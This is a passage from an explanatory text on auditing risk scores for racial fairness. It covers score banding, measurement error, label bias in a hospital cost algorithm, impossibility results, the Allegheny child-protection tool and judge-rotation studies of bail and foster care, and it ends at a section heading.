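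A wide band does no harm if everyone in it has the same chance of service. Bands should be narrow where the service rate changes quickly, such as around a cutoff, and can be wider elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues merged questionnaire scores of 13 to 16 into one band and scores of 1 to 4 into another, to get comparable numbers at the two ends. White clients more often had high scores, so they may have been nearer the top of the highest band. Checking any racial gap in that band would require comparing service rates at each score.

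If score bands are too narrow, each one contains too few people to compare. At a service rate of 15%, all ten people in a group of ten will go unserved by chance about one time in five. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest group in which any result could show a disadvantage. If 90% of all people are refused, that minimum is 35, and a group of 35 shows a disadvantage only if every member is refused.

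Sometimes only one group has members at a given score. If nobody in B scores 10, the groups can't be compared at 10, where the service rate is probably highest. The pooled estimate gives that score zero weight, so it leaves out the members of A who scored 10 without warning. An extremely biased score could keep everyone in B out of the top band and still show equal service rates at every score where both groups appear.

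### Random error in the score

A score can be wrong without favoring a group. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) describes random error as fluctuation that averages to zero over repeated measurements and is unrelated to a person's true value. For example, a client may score 6 on one day and 8 on another. Averaging repeated measurements reduces this error but does not remove bias.

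Random error still causes trouble for an audit, because people with the same noisy score do not necessarily have the same need. Suppose a questionnaire score equals real need plus random error, both follow a bell curve, and their spread is the same in each group. The reliability, λ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real need. Among members of A with score s, the average need is then

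λ·s + (1 − λ)·μ_A

where μ_A is the average need in group A. The formula for B uses μ_B, so at any score the two groups' average need differs by (1 − λ)(μ_A − μ_B). With a reliability of 0.6 and average needs of 6 in A and 5 in B, people with a score of 8 have an average need of 7.2 in A and 6.8 in B. Adjusting for the score has removed only 60% of the difference in need.

If staff can see how needy people are and serve them accordingly, A's members will get the service more often than B's at the same score, which an auditor could mistake for favoritism. Equally needy people in A and B have the same chance of each score, so if staff follow the score alone, they also have the same chance of service. Random error then makes the system less accurate for everyone but, unlike the biased score in case 1, creates no gap between equally needy members of A and B.

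More data makes the false alarm more likely, because a larger sample makes even a small leftover association statistically significant. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. The correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions, adjusting for the ratings left a false association 92% of the time.

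Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that a moderately reliable control could do worse than a very unreliable one. Zoh and colleagues traced this to the assumption that both predictors are equally unreliable. When only the control has random error, lower reliability always leaves a larger false association. This result is more relevant to an audit, where group membership is usually recorded far more accurately than need. An auditor can estimate a questionnaire's reliability by having two workers interview the same clients separately, and then use a model that allows for the error.

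### What recent methods certify

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 offer statistical guarantees for fairness audits, but the guarantees differ. Ferrara and colleagues give a test for unequal overall rates that works for both large and small groups. It limits how often an auditor reports a disparity that is due only to chance, but it does not establish that a system is fair.

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, go further and issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the confidence interval contains zero. Their guarantee limits how often a fair model fails, but not how often an unfair one passes. A band of 215 people per group with a real 3-point gap would receive a certificate about 86% of the time, and the chance would be higher for a smaller band.

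In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) set a tolerance for disparity in advance. Their formal test declares a violation only if the lower confidence bound for the disparity is above that tolerance. They add a more sensitive screening test for early warnings. In their main settings, the strongest version of the screening test raises an alarm about 13% of the time for a group exactly at the tolerance, compared with 5% for the formal test. Neither test certifies fairness when it finds no violation.

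Agencies that check their data repeatedly are more likely to get a false alarm. If nothing is wrong, twelve monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops an audit for evidence that arrives over time. The audit also allows a tolerance instead of requiring exact equality.

Location complicates these tests because outcomes cluster by neighborhood. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, ask regulators to declare who is comparable, and how much local variation is legitimate, before anyone examines the outcomes. In their simulated cities, a threshold borrowed from another population flagged up to 21% of fair systems. Setting the threshold separately for each city brought that rate close to the intended 5%, but the audit then detected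 only 22% of unfair systems. The researchers therefore consider an audit that finds no unfairness to be weak evidence that a system is fair.

None of these methods tests whether a risk score is right for both groups. Huang and Hooker take their measure of risk as given, although the insurance industry disputed it. Jafta and colleagues let regulators, experts and affected communities decide which people are comparable. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test of whether a ranking still depends on group when the auditor holds task-relevant features fixed, but the auditor must choose those features.

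### What an audit should print

For each band, an audit should print the number of people in each group, the number served, the rates, and the gap with its interval. It should also give the pooled gap, any margin fixed in advance, and the number of people whose scores only one group received. Here is an invented example:

| Score band | Group A served | Group B served | Gap in points (95% interval) |
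|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 35 of 700 (5%) | 36 of 900 (4%) | 1.0 (−1.1 to 3.1) |
| 5–8 | 135 of 900 (15%) | 102 of 850 (12%) | 3.0 (−0.2 to 6.2) |
| 9–10 | 165 of 550 (30%) | 108 of 400 (27%) | 3.0 (−2.8 to 8.8) |
| Pooled over bands | | | 2.3 (0.3 to 4.2) |
| Everyone, unadjusted | 335 of 2,150 (15.6%) | 246 of 2,150 (11.4%) | 4.1 (2.1 to 6.2) |

The gap is significant in the pooled estimate but not in any single band. With a margin of 2 points, the equivalence test would return "insufficient information", because the 90% interval runs from 0.6 to 3.9. An appendix should give the same counts for each individual score, so readers can check whether the gap comes from the width of the bands.

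Intervals also show which pass-or-fail verdicts could easily change. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the passing limit, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did.

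## Testing the score against real need

A larger sample makes a comparison at equal scores more precise, but it cannot show whether the score is right. For that, an auditor has to check whether people with the same score are equally needy, whichever group they belong to. Let H be a yardstick of need that does not come from the score. For each score s, the auditor calculates

G(s) = E(H | score = s, B) − E(H | score = s, A)

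If G is zero at every score, the score is calibrated across groups against this measure. If the service is a benefit and G is positive, members of B must be needier than members of A to get the same priority. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues ran this test on the medical cost score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), a well-known study of a biased label.

### Equal enrollment at the same score

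The study took place at a large academic hospital with a care management program that gives patients with complex health needs extra primary care appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Each year, a commercial algorithm scored patients using the previous year's insurance claims. The program automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for enrollment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

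The sample covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Many patients appear in more than one year, so the researchers counted patient-years, with 11,929 for Black patients and 88,080 for white patients. About 1.3% of these patient-years led to enrollment.

The researchers checked whether enrollment depended on race among patients with the same score. They simulated a race-blind lottery by drawing patients at random within each percentile of the score, keeping each percentile's actual enrollment rate. The lottery would produce a program that was 18.3% Black. The real program was 19.2% Black, a difference well within what chance would produce (P = 0.83). The data are therefore consistent with conditional parity.

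The lottery test pools results across scores, so gaps in opposite directions at different scores could cancel out and be missed. It also uses only about 1,300 enrollments, so chance alone could move the Black share by 2 percentage points either way. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the algorithm's bias, but a difference of 0.9 percentage points is too small to establish that.

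Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 19.2% of the program, which implies an overall service rate of about 2.1%, compared with 1.2% for white patients. An auditor who looked only at overall rates and at rates for equal scores would have seen no sign of harm to Black patients.

### Sicker at the same score

The main measure of need was the number of chronic conditions active in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, where automatic enrollment began, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8. Across the whole sample, Black patients averaged 1.9 conditions and white patients 1.2, yet their average scores were almost the same, at the 52nd and 50th percentiles. This resembles case 3, in which a biased score hides one group's much greater need. Black patients did get more of the service, but the difference was smaller than their health warranted.

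A count of diagnosed conditions can miss illness, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.3 a year against 4.9, so the count may understate how sick they were. The researchers therefore also used measurements from clinics and laboratories. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than white patients', and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over several months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier medical studies, the blood pressure difference implies a 7.6% higher death rate, and the HbA1c difference a 30% higher one. Black patients also had worse kidney function, more severe anemia and higher cholesterol. The researchers ruled out any large effect of the program on these measures.

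Cost was the only measure that showed almost no gap. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 a year in costs and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

### How an accurate prediction of cost becomes a biased measure of health

The algorithm did not use race, but it was trained to predict cost. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less than care for white patients with the same specific conditions.

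A simple model shows what follows. Suppose each condition adds k dollars to a patient's expected cost, and Black patients cost g dollars less at every level of illness:

- for white patients, cost = k·H;
- for Black patients, cost = k·H − g.

Suppose each condition adds k to a patient's cost, and Black patients cost g less than white patients with the same number of conditions. A perfect prediction of cost then gives the score s to white patients with s/k conditions and to Black patients with (s + g)/k conditions. At every score, Black patients have g/k more conditions. If g is $1,800 and k is $3,600, the gap is half a condition. Predicting cost more accurately does not reduce this gap.

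Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off from work and child care. They also point to distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients. In a randomized trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Black patients in the hospital's data had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit late treatment.

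To estimate how many Black patients the bias kept out, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, one at a time, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally sick. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is probably the study's most quoted result, but replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have a smaller effect. The swaps relied on how sick patients turned out to be, which no algorithm could know in advance, and they never replaced a healthy white patient with a sicker white one. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents the result as the effect of changing the measure, which is an easy mistake to make.

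### What happened with other labels

The researchers measured that effect directly by training three new models in the same way, without race, and changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
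|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is most accurate on the label it was trained to predict, but the differences in accuracy are modest compared with the difference in who gets help. Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubles the Black share of the top-scoring group. Avoidable cost is an interesting compromise because preventing emergencies is a large part of the program's purpose. A hospital that cares mainly about savings could still defend using total cost, but it would have to state that priority and could not call the score a measure of need.

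Doctors could have achieved much the same result with the original score. Enrolling as many people as before at each percentile, but picking those with the worst predicted health, would have made the program 26.9% Black and broken conditional parity.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* supports changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions, using a different method: a metric based on how learnable each group's data are. Among patients rated high-risk by total cost, Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on this metric. When the rating used chronic conditions, that difference was no longer statistically significant, but significant differences remained among lower-risk patients.

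### When more data makes a biased score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that an agency that tries to compensate for a biased label by adding more information about each person can make its risk score worse.

Let S be a person's predicted score from a few inputs, and S + D the score after the agency adds another input. Both models are trained on the label, but the agency wants to predict real need, H. If both make the best possible prediction of the label, the new input changes the average squared error against need by

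E(D²) − 2·E(D·H)

When the label is need itself, E(D·H) equals E(D²), so the error falls by E(D²) and adding information never makes the score worse. When the label is biased, the new input may improve the prediction of the label without adding any information about need. In that case, E(D·H) is zero and the error rises by E(D²). The error rises even more if the input raises the scores of less needy people.

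Their main example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer offenses, since each one was more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that knows the neighborhood will correctly predict more future arrests for this person. But if people in the two neighborhoods are otherwise about equally likely to offend, anyone who treats that prediction as a measure of crime will wrongly expect this person to commit more of it.

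The researchers then used a synthetic version of the care management data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, and the other with only the 128 that described current health. At every program size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

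But leaving inputs out is not always safe. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that rates applicants by neighborhood and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores can be calibrated, yet it turns away creditworthy minority applicants who live in risky areas. Loan default measures fairly directly what the bank wants to know, so adding income and credit history should improve its scores. The agency has to judge how well its label measures need before it can decide whether an extra input will help.

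### How the manufacturer and regulators responded

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer. The company repeated the test on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to build the improvement into a future version of the algorithm.

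Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, owned the algorithm, which Government Technology identifies as Impact Pro. In October 2019 New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company welcomed the study's confirmation that its model was "highly predictive of cost". The company also said the score was only one of many things doctors were meant to consider.

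Predicting cost accurately does not answer the complaint that cost misrepresents need. The point about doctors is more reasonable, but the racial makeup of the hospital's program was almost the same as if patients had been chosen at random at each score. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked whether the fault was in the tool or in how one hospital used it, since good practice is to combine costs with other information. The score had the same bias in the company's national test, which covered a much larger population, so the score's bias was not limited to one hospital. The test does not show how other hospitals used the score to enroll patients.

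### The objection to comparing people at equal need

An auditor can detect the cost score's bias by comparing the health of people with the same score. The equal-need gap is the difference in scores between people with the same health, and it can be large even when the score is accurate.

Suppose a score has two bands. In both groups, 80% of the people in the high band and 20% of those in the low band truly need the service. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are in the high band. The agency serves everyone in the high band and nobody else.

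| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In the high band | 50 | 20 |
| In need and served | 40 | 16 |
| In need but in the low band | 10 | 16 |
| Share of needy people served | 80% | 50% |

The score means the same thing in both groups, and the agency treats everyone with the same score alike. Still, needy people in B are much less likely to get the service. This is inframarginality again, and Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that we should expect such gaps from any algorithm that captures individual risk accurately.

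Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, applied a standard risk model to data from a national lung cancer screening trial. If doctors screened everyone with a risk above 2%, they would miss 44% of Hispanic people with lung cancer, 28% of Asian people, 13% of white people and 10% of Black people. To miss about 15% of cases in each group, they would have to lower the cutoff to 1.1% for Hispanic people and raise it to 2.3% for Black people. Some Hispanic people would then have scans likely to do them more harm than good, while some Black people would no longer be offered a worthwhile scan. This conclusion depends on the risk estimates being accurate for each group.

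According to the same review, the medical cost score was biased because its label was wrong, but poor calibration does not always do much damage. Coots and colleagues built a diabetes model without race that clearly misjudged the risk of several groups. Adding race changed the screening advice for only 6% of people, most of them close to the cutoff, and raised the estimated benefit of screening by 0.2%. An auditor who finds a gap in calibration should therefore work out how many decisions it changes.

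### Why a score usually cannot pass both tests

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the limit that Mitchell and colleagues summarize. Unless two groups are equally needy or the score predicts perfectly, a calibrated score cannot match the groups' averages both among needy people and among everyone else. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. If a score estimates the probability of need and is calibrated within each group, its average in a group equals the share of the group in need, p. Let y be the average score of needy people and x the average score of everyone else. Then

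p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, so p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same too, so p must also be the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where y = 1 and x = 0. In the two-band example, needy people have an average score of 68% in A and 50% in B.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) looked for a compromise in *On Fairness and Calibration* and found that a calibrated score can equalize only one kind of error, with a result no better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions. In the two-band example, an agency with no better information about B could match the two groups' average scores for needy people only by giving everyone in A a score of 50%, which would make the score useless for choosing among them.

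Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar conflict for yes-or-no ratings, such as "high risk". Her formula links the share of people in a group who reoffend, p, to three features of the rating:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who are rated high-risk. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who are not rated high-risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV but different reoffending rates (p), they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

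The formula helps explain a dispute over COMPAS, the tool that rates defendants. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the ratings were equally reliable and the false-negative rates were equal, the formula would give a false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Their false-negative rate was actually lower, which widens the gap.

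These results assume the recorded outcome is correct. If arrests exaggerate the difference in reoffending between Black and white defendants, the real difference is smaller than the recorded 51% versus 39%, and the formula justifies less of the gap. An agency therefore cannot answer a charge of label bias by citing an impossibility theorem.

### Which comparison to use

When a score predicts a future event, such as a hospital stay next year, it is better to compare need among people with the same score, because a difference in overall need between groups does not by itself produce a gap in that comparison. Comparing service among equally needy people is the better test when the need already exists and the agency could have found it.

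An auditor should compare need separately at each score, or close to the cutoff. Comparing average need among everyone served, which economists call an outcome test, brings back the problem of inframarginality. If most of the people served in A are far above the cutoff and most in B are just above it, those in A will be needier on average even when the score is accurate and the cutoff is the same. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) traces the outcome test to Gary Becker, who wanted to avoid the omitted-variable problem of comparing decision rates. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that inframarginality can make the test misleading in practice.

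Comparing people at the same score can also suggest bias where there is none. If one group is needier overall, random error in the score leaves its members needier, on average, at any given score. Black patients were sicker overall, so an auditor could wonder whether the medical cost score was noisy rather than biased.

Noise alone is unlikely to explain the result. In the simple model of random error, the gap at any score cannot exceed the overall gap between the groups, which was 0.7 conditions, but the gap at the 97th percentile was 1.0. This is only a rough check, because illness does not follow a bell curve.

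Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a more detailed test in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*. They converted the scores in the synthetic data into predictions of the number of chronic conditions and grouped patients whose records were similar in the ways that predict illness. On average, the predictions were almost exactly right, at 1.35 conditions against 1.36 observed. But they were 0.78 conditions too low for a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too high for the healthier groups.

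Part of the racial gap came from this general tendency to understate severe illness, since 49% of Black patients and 33% of white patients were in the high-blood-pressure group. The rest came from gaps between Black and white patients in the same group. In the high-blood-pressure group, the score understated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than white patients'. A model trained on chronic conditions instead of cost had no detectable racial gap within any group, though a small gap of 0.13 remained overall.

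The two comparisons are more convincing together than either is alone, because they can mislead an auditor in opposite directions. Random error makes the needier group look wronged when the auditor compares people with the same score, while inframarginality usually makes that group look favored when the auditor compares people with the same need. If a group does worse in both comparisons, its scores are probably too low. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, so a score that tracked cost would rank them lower.

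## Auditing when need cannot be observed directly

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the medical cost score against blood tests. Child protection agencies have no comparable test of whether a child is in danger at home. They have only records of later events, such as a new report of neglect or a court order to remove the child, and an agency's own decisions affect those events.

### Three problems with recorded outcomes

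The decision under audit hides some outcomes. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial never learns whether that person would have come to court. Once a child enters foster care, nobody can observe what would have happened at home. An auditor who studies only people with recorded outcomes is studying a group that the decision makers selected. Suppose Black and white defendants are equally risky, but judges release Black defendants only if they look very safe and are less strict with white defendants. The released Black defendants will then commit fewer offenses than the released white defendants, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that Black defendants are less risky in general.

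A service can also change the outcome. Suppose 40% of the people with a given score, in both groups, would go to the hospital without help, and the service halves that risk. If the agency serves 60% of group A and 20% of group B, then 28% of A and 36% of B will go to the hospital. B would look needier in a calibration test, although the groups started out the same. Equal service rates make this distortion milder. If the risks without help are 40% in A and 50% in B, and the agency serves 60% of each, then 28% of A and 35% of B will go to the hospital. The test would show a gap of 7 percentage points when the real gap in need is 10. The medical study largely avoided the problem because so few patients entered the program.

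The recorded outcome may itself be a decision by the agency or a court. If investigators remove Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, a score trained on removals will be too high for Black children. Testing the score against removals will not reveal the error, just as testing a crime prediction against arrests will not reveal biased policing.

To deal with the first two problems, researchers define need as the outcome a person would have if the agency did not intervene. They then have to estimate that outcome for people the agency did intervene with.

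### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. An investigation burdens the family because a caseworker visits the home, questions teachers and relatives, and may ask a court to remove the child. It can also protect a child, so failing to investigate a dangerous case does harm too.

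*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how the tool works. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the state defines it. For other reports, which mostly concern neglect, call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate. The screener reads the allegations, looks up the family's records and then runs the tool. The tool uses earlier referrals, court and jail records, use of other county services and birth records, but not race. It scores every child in the home from 1 to 20 and shows only the highest score.

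If that score is above 17 and the family has a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number. The default is then to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to. Since late 2018, a low-risk notice has recommended against investigating some families with low scores and no young children, but screeners can ignore it without approval. Investigators never see the score.

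### Three comparisons in one county

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019 that the county could choose whether to investigate. They classified a referral as Black if it included at least one Black child, and about half did. A later version of the tool let them calculate scores for referrals going back to 2013, before any screener had seen a score.

The table shows how much more often staff investigated referrals involving Black children than those involving white children, in percentage points.

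| What the comparison holds fixed | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| The score and the referral's characteristics | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Potential for later maltreatment | 8.8 to 10.5 | 6.2 to 7.2 |

The characteristics include the type of allegation, who reported it, and the number and ages of the children. Adjusting for these alone leaves a gap of 8.7 points, so the score accounts for only another 2.3 points. Conditional parity therefore failed by a wide margin even before the tool was introduced.

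An auditor who compared only referrals with the same score would conclude that the tool removed almost half of the gap. Among referrals with equal potential for maltreatment, the gap fell by less than a third.

The gap is larger at equal potential than at the same score, but these figures alone cannot show that the score overstates Black children's risk. The researchers measured potential by whether a child would enter foster care within six months if left at home. This is rare, and only 5% of referrals led to a removal within three months. Most children of both races therefore count as having no potential, so comparing Black and white children in that group is close to comparing all Black and white children. Inframarginality can also create a gap, since Black children who never enter foster care may still have been at higher risk than white children who never do.

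The gap at the same score could also understate the unfairness. If removals exaggerate the danger to Black children, a white child is in more danger than a Black child with the same score. Adjusting for the score would then wrongly attribute part of an unfair gap to a difference in danger.

### What the tool changed

Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated the tool's effect by comparing the racial gap in investigations before and after August 2016. The method assumes that without the tool, investigation rates for the two groups would have moved in parallel. They found no steady trend in the gap beforehand, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

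The tool reduced the gap by 3.3 points overall and by 3.1 points among referrals with the same score. The effect was largest among referrals scoring 18 to 20, for which the county had made investigation the default. In that group, the tool cut a 9.2-point gap by 6.0 points. The overall gap fell sharply in the tool's first year and then partly returned, but the reduction among high-risk referrals lasted.

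The researchers also looked at removals within three months. For this outcome they had a comparison group, the abuse reports that staff must investigate whatever the score. They estimated that the tool reduced the racial gap in removals by 1.7 points, or 48%. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly no change to a reduction of 3.5 points.

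The gap can narrow because staff investigate fewer Black families or more white ones, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also counted apparent mistakes. The share of referrals that staff did not investigate but in which a child entered foster care within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. The larger proportional drop for white children suggests that the tool added high-risk white families whom screeners had been missing. Investigations that confirmed no allegation became less common for both groups. Among high-risk referrals, however, more investigations ended without a foster care placement, which is a drawback of the default unless those families received useful help.

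*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) is an independent evaluation done for the county. Its results suggested that decisions became more accurate, particularly for white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that it covered only 17 months of the tool's use and had limited power to detect effects.

Two of the three researchers behind the 2026 results, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, built the tool under contract with the county. They still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a company that sells data analytics consulting. They disclosed these ties. Their data are not public, but other researchers can apply to the county for access. An independent replication would be valuable.

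### Using chance to fill in missing outcomes

Some agencies assign cases to workers by rotation. If some workers are stricter than others, similar people then get different decisions by chance. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used this variation in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* to estimate how defendants in New York City would have behaved if judges had released them.

Their data cover 595,186 cases and 268 judges from 2008 to 2013. Each courthouse rotated its judges through day and night shifts, so defendants arrested at about the same time and place were assigned a judge more or less at random. The researchers counted a missed court date or a new arrest before trial as misconduct. They could observe misconduct only for released defendants, and judges released 77% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants.

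Chance decides which defendants a judge sees, so if a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants should match the rate in the whole population. No real judge releases everyone, but some come close. Arnold and colleagues therefore plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%, separately for each race. For example, if judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of a group see misconduct rates of 34%, 36% and 38%, the line reaches 40% at full release. The actual estimates of the misconduct rate at full release were 33.8% for white defendants and 40.0% for Black defendants.

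Call this estimated rate μ. It makes it possible to work out how a judge treats people with the same potential for misconduct:

P(released | would commit misconduct) = P(released and commits misconduct) / μ

P(released | would not) = P(released and commits no misconduct) / (1 − μ)

Court records contain everything on the right-hand side except μ. Here is an invented judge who sees equal numbers of defendants from two groups:

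| Per 100 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimated) | 30 | 40 |
| Released | 87 | 79 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 24 | 28 |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 80% | 70% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 90% | 85% |

The overall gap in release rates is 8 points. The gap is 10 points among the 35% of defendants who would commit misconduct if released and 5 points among the rest. The weighted average of these, 6.75 points, is the gap between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The other 1.25 points come from a difference in risk.

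In New York, judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants in the same court and period. Arnold and colleagues' most conservative estimate is that 4.2 points of this gap, or 62%, remained between defendants with equal potential for misconduct. When they also adjusted for criminal history and type of charge, the gap fell by another 0.7 points. They treat that further drop as included-variable bias, because a judge can disadvantage Black defendants by giving too much weight to such facts.

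### What the method assumes

Cases must reach workers effectively at random within the same place and time. Researchers can check whether defendants' recorded traits predict which judge they get. In New York, those traits mostly did not predict the judge. An agency that sends its hardest cases to its most experienced staff would fail this check.

The worker must also affect the outcome only through the decision under study. This is plausible for a bail judge, who sees a defendant for a few minutes, but less so for a child protection investigator, who spends weeks with a family and may refer the parents to counseling.

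Extending the line is most reliable when some workers are already near its end. In New York, a straight line and two kinds of curve produced similar estimates. The method does not require all judges to agree on which defendants are riskiest. Many studies of this type need that assumption, and critics often doubt it.

Even if all this holds, the recorded outcome may not be the right one to use, since new arrests depend partly on policing. Arnold and colleagues take differences in policing as given and measure only the disparity that the bail decision adds.

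### Michigan's screeners and investigators

*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to child protection in Michigan. The state hotline sends each call to the screener who has been waiting longest, and local offices assign most investigations by rotation. The researchers measured a child's potential for future maltreatment by whether the agency would investigate again within six months if the child stayed at home. This outcome is missing only for children placed in foster care, about 2% of calls, because children whose calls aren't investigated stay at home. If a screener's calls almost never end in foster care, nearly all the outcomes are observed, as they would be for a judge who releases everyone.

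The table shows how much higher the rate was for Black children than for white children, in percentage points.

| Decision | No adjustment | Ordinary adjustments | Equal potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener orders an investigation | 5.3 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Investigator places the child in foster care | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Adjusting for the usual facts, such as the child's age and the type of allegation, makes both gaps look smaller than they are at equal potential. For foster care, even the unadjusted gap is too small. White children in investigated families were more likely to need another investigation (an estimated 17.5%, compared with 15.5% for Black children), so equal treatment would have meant placing white children slightly more often.

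Across both decisions, a call about a Black child was 1.1 percentage points, or 55%, more likely to end in foster care than a call about a white child with the same potential. Screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of that gap and investigators for the rest.

The gap was much wider among children who would have faced another investigation. Michigan placed 8.5% of the Black children in this group and 4.5% of the white children in foster care, a difference of 4 points. Among the other children the difference was about 0.5 points, but they make up about six in seven children, so each group accounts for roughly half the overall gap. Baron and colleagues suggest that Michigan may be leaving too many white children in dangerous homes, since earlier research there found that children on the borderline of placement did better in foster care. Parents might well disagree, and the study does not count their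 loss. But an auditor who treated foster care purely as a burden would recommend placing fewer Black children, which could leave some of them in danger.

A new investigation also depends partly on the system, because someone has to report the family and a screener has to act on the report. If people report Black families too readily, Black children's measured potential is too high, and the real gap is larger than the estimate. The researchers found similar results with other measures, including later foster care.

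### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

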